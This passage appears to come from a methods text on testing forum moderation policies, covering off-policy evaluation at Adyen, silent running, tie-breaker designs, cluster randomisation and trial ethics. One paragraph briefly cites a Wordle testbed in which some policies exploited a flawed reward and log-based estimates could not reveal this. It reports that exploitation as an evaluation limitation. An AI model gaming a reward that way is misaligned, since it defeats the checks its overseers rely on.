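A forum with good logs can screen candidate policies before it tests any of them on people. *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) describes how a payments company did this. Adyen's software adjusts the details of a card payment to make the bank more likely to approve it. Live tests of new versions were slow, and the 58% that turned out flat or inconclusive took up more than 20 weeks of testing a year.

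Adyen's system normally chose the action it rated best, so most of its log contained no useful probabilities. But it assigned a small share of payments at random to explore alternatives, and Egg could calculate the propensities for those. Over a year, Egg compared off-policy estimates with the results of completed live tests. Plain and weighted importance sampling both had correlations above 0.8 with the test results in every week. The direct method had a negative correlation and the doubly robust estimator had one close to zero, probably because both used the same inaccurate reward model.

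These results are encouraging, but Egg reports correlations and not the size of the errors, so the estimates could rank the versions well and still be too high or too low. If the correlation is between approval rates rather than gains over the old version, some of it may come from differences between tests that are unrelated to which version was better. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because each payment involves one decision with a quick outcome and there was a lot of data. The noise in the estimates mostly disappeared only at about a million transactions. A forum with 10,000 threads has far less data, and its threads involve several decisions.

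Egg recommends using the estimates as a filter before live tests, not as a replacement for them. At Adyen, wrongly rejecting a good version was worse than wrongly accepting a bad one, which a live test would catch later, so a lenient filter made sense. A forum's filter should be somewhat stricter, because a live test of a bad moderation policy exposes people to abuse or silences them before the test catches the problem.

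A filter also needs enough relevant data. In *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a harmless variant of the logging policy had an estimated score of 0.397 and scored between 0.385 and 0.401 in actual play. The log had practically no usable games for the policies that exploited the flawed reward, so only actual play could show how bad they were.

### From silent running to a live comparison

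A candidate that passes the filter can first run silently, receiving live threads and recording what it would do without acting, as the AI Clinician did in its first hospital study. The locked-flag rule would fail this test on the first day, because it would never recommend a warning. Silent running also shows how often the candidate disagrees with the moderators, which the forum needs to know to plan the size of a trial. It can't show how people would respond to the candidate's warnings.

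In the next stage, the software randomises only borderline cases. It might always warn threads with a risk score above 0.8, never warn those below 0.4, and warn each of the rest with probability 0.5. Statisticians call this a *tie-breaker design*. Kluger and Owen (2021), in *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs*, recommend it when refusing a treatment to the people who most deserve it would be unfair or uneconomical.

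Choosing the width of the borderline band involves a trade-off between precision and short-term results. Owen and Varian (2020), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, showed that in a simple model where outcomes change steadily with the score, precision keeps increasing as the band widens and is highest when everyone is randomised. Short-term results are best with no randomisation, assuming the score ranks cases well. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* describes a related trade-off in setting the probabilities. Favouring actions that already seem to work makes estimates less noisy, but the log may then have too little data on actions that a future candidate policy would take.

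The results from this stage apply only to the band, so they could show that warnings help threads with scores between 0.4 and 0.8, but not whether they help threads at 0.9. The results can still improve the candidate policy. In *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) ran simulations in which they trained policies on data from earlier randomised experiments before deploying them. Policies that adapted to each case did better than fixed ones when the effect differed between cases, but brought little benefit otherwise.

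Finally, the forum can assign whole threads at random to the old policy or the new one. This tests what the earlier stages had to assume, including how interventions in the same thread interact and how moderators react to the software. The forum should choose its main outcome and the trial's length beforehand, since checking the results daily and stopping at the first good one produces many false successes.

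### When one warning affects other threads

The assumption that runs don't affect one another is much less safe on a forum than in a simulation, because the same people take part in many threads. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 threads would break down if nobody received a warning. The forum posts warnings in 500 threads chosen at random. The warnings prevent 25 breakdowns, but the people who received them start fights that cause 25 more breakdowns in the other threads. Only 5% of the warned threads break down, compared with 15% of the rest, so warnings seem to cut the breakdown rate by 10 percentage points even though the forum still has 100 breakdowns in total.

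The bias can also go the other way. If people who see a public warning behave better everywhere, the unwarned threads improve too, and the comparison understates the benefit.

A forum can reduce the problem by randomising larger units, such as whole communities, so that most of the people who influence one another receive the same policy. This costs precision because threads from one community tend to have similar outcomes. If each community contributes m threads and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the required sample grows by a factor of

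1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 threads per community and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the trial needs about 860 threads per arm instead of 440. That is only 43 communities per arm. Re-randomising each community's policy every week would provide more comparisons, but the effect of one week's policy might continue into the next.

### Withholding and adding warnings

A trial treats some people worse than others if the intervention works. With 440 threads per arm, and breakdown rates of 10% without a warning and 5% with one, the unwarned arm has about 22 more breakdowns. Whether the trial does harm depends on what the forum did before. If moderators used to warn all such threads, the trial causes those 22 breakdowns. If they warned none, it prevents 22, but it also sends about 418 warnings that prevent no breakdown and may irritate people.

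Medicine, like moderation, can randomise interventions. It invented most of these designs and uses them for serious illness. The recent septic shock trial randomised 1,000 adults. The protocol *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a staged version for people with chronic pain, in which an ordinary four-week trial will help to set the probabilities for a 12-week micro-randomised one. Doctors can't ethically withhold treatment at random from a patient who clearly needs it, and a forum has comparable cases, such as credible threats or posts that reveal somebody's home address.

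The argument for randomising is stronger when limited to the many moderation decisions that have small, reversible effects, occur thousands of times a month and show their results within hours. The two Reddit studies described earlier found that moderators disagree about many of these decisions, so the outcome already depends partly on who reviews the comment. Randomising in such cases makes the treatment of users only slightly more arbitrary, and it produces evidence that could help later users.

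Consent is a bigger problem for forums than for medicine. People volunteer for a trial such as HeartSteps, while most forum users don't know a trial is happening. The person at risk may not be the one whose treatment the software randomises, because a withheld warning mostly harms the target of the abuse. A forum can tell its users that it runs trials, have somebody independent review the plan, and set a rule in advance for stopping early if one arm does much worse. It should also let moderators step in at any time, and record when they do.

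These safeguards leave gaps in the evidence. A forum that always acts on credible threats cannot learn from its own data what would have happened if it had done nothing, so no trial will show whether its usual response is the best one. It can still randomise between two responses that moderators consider equally safe, such as an immediate suspension with or without a private explanation.
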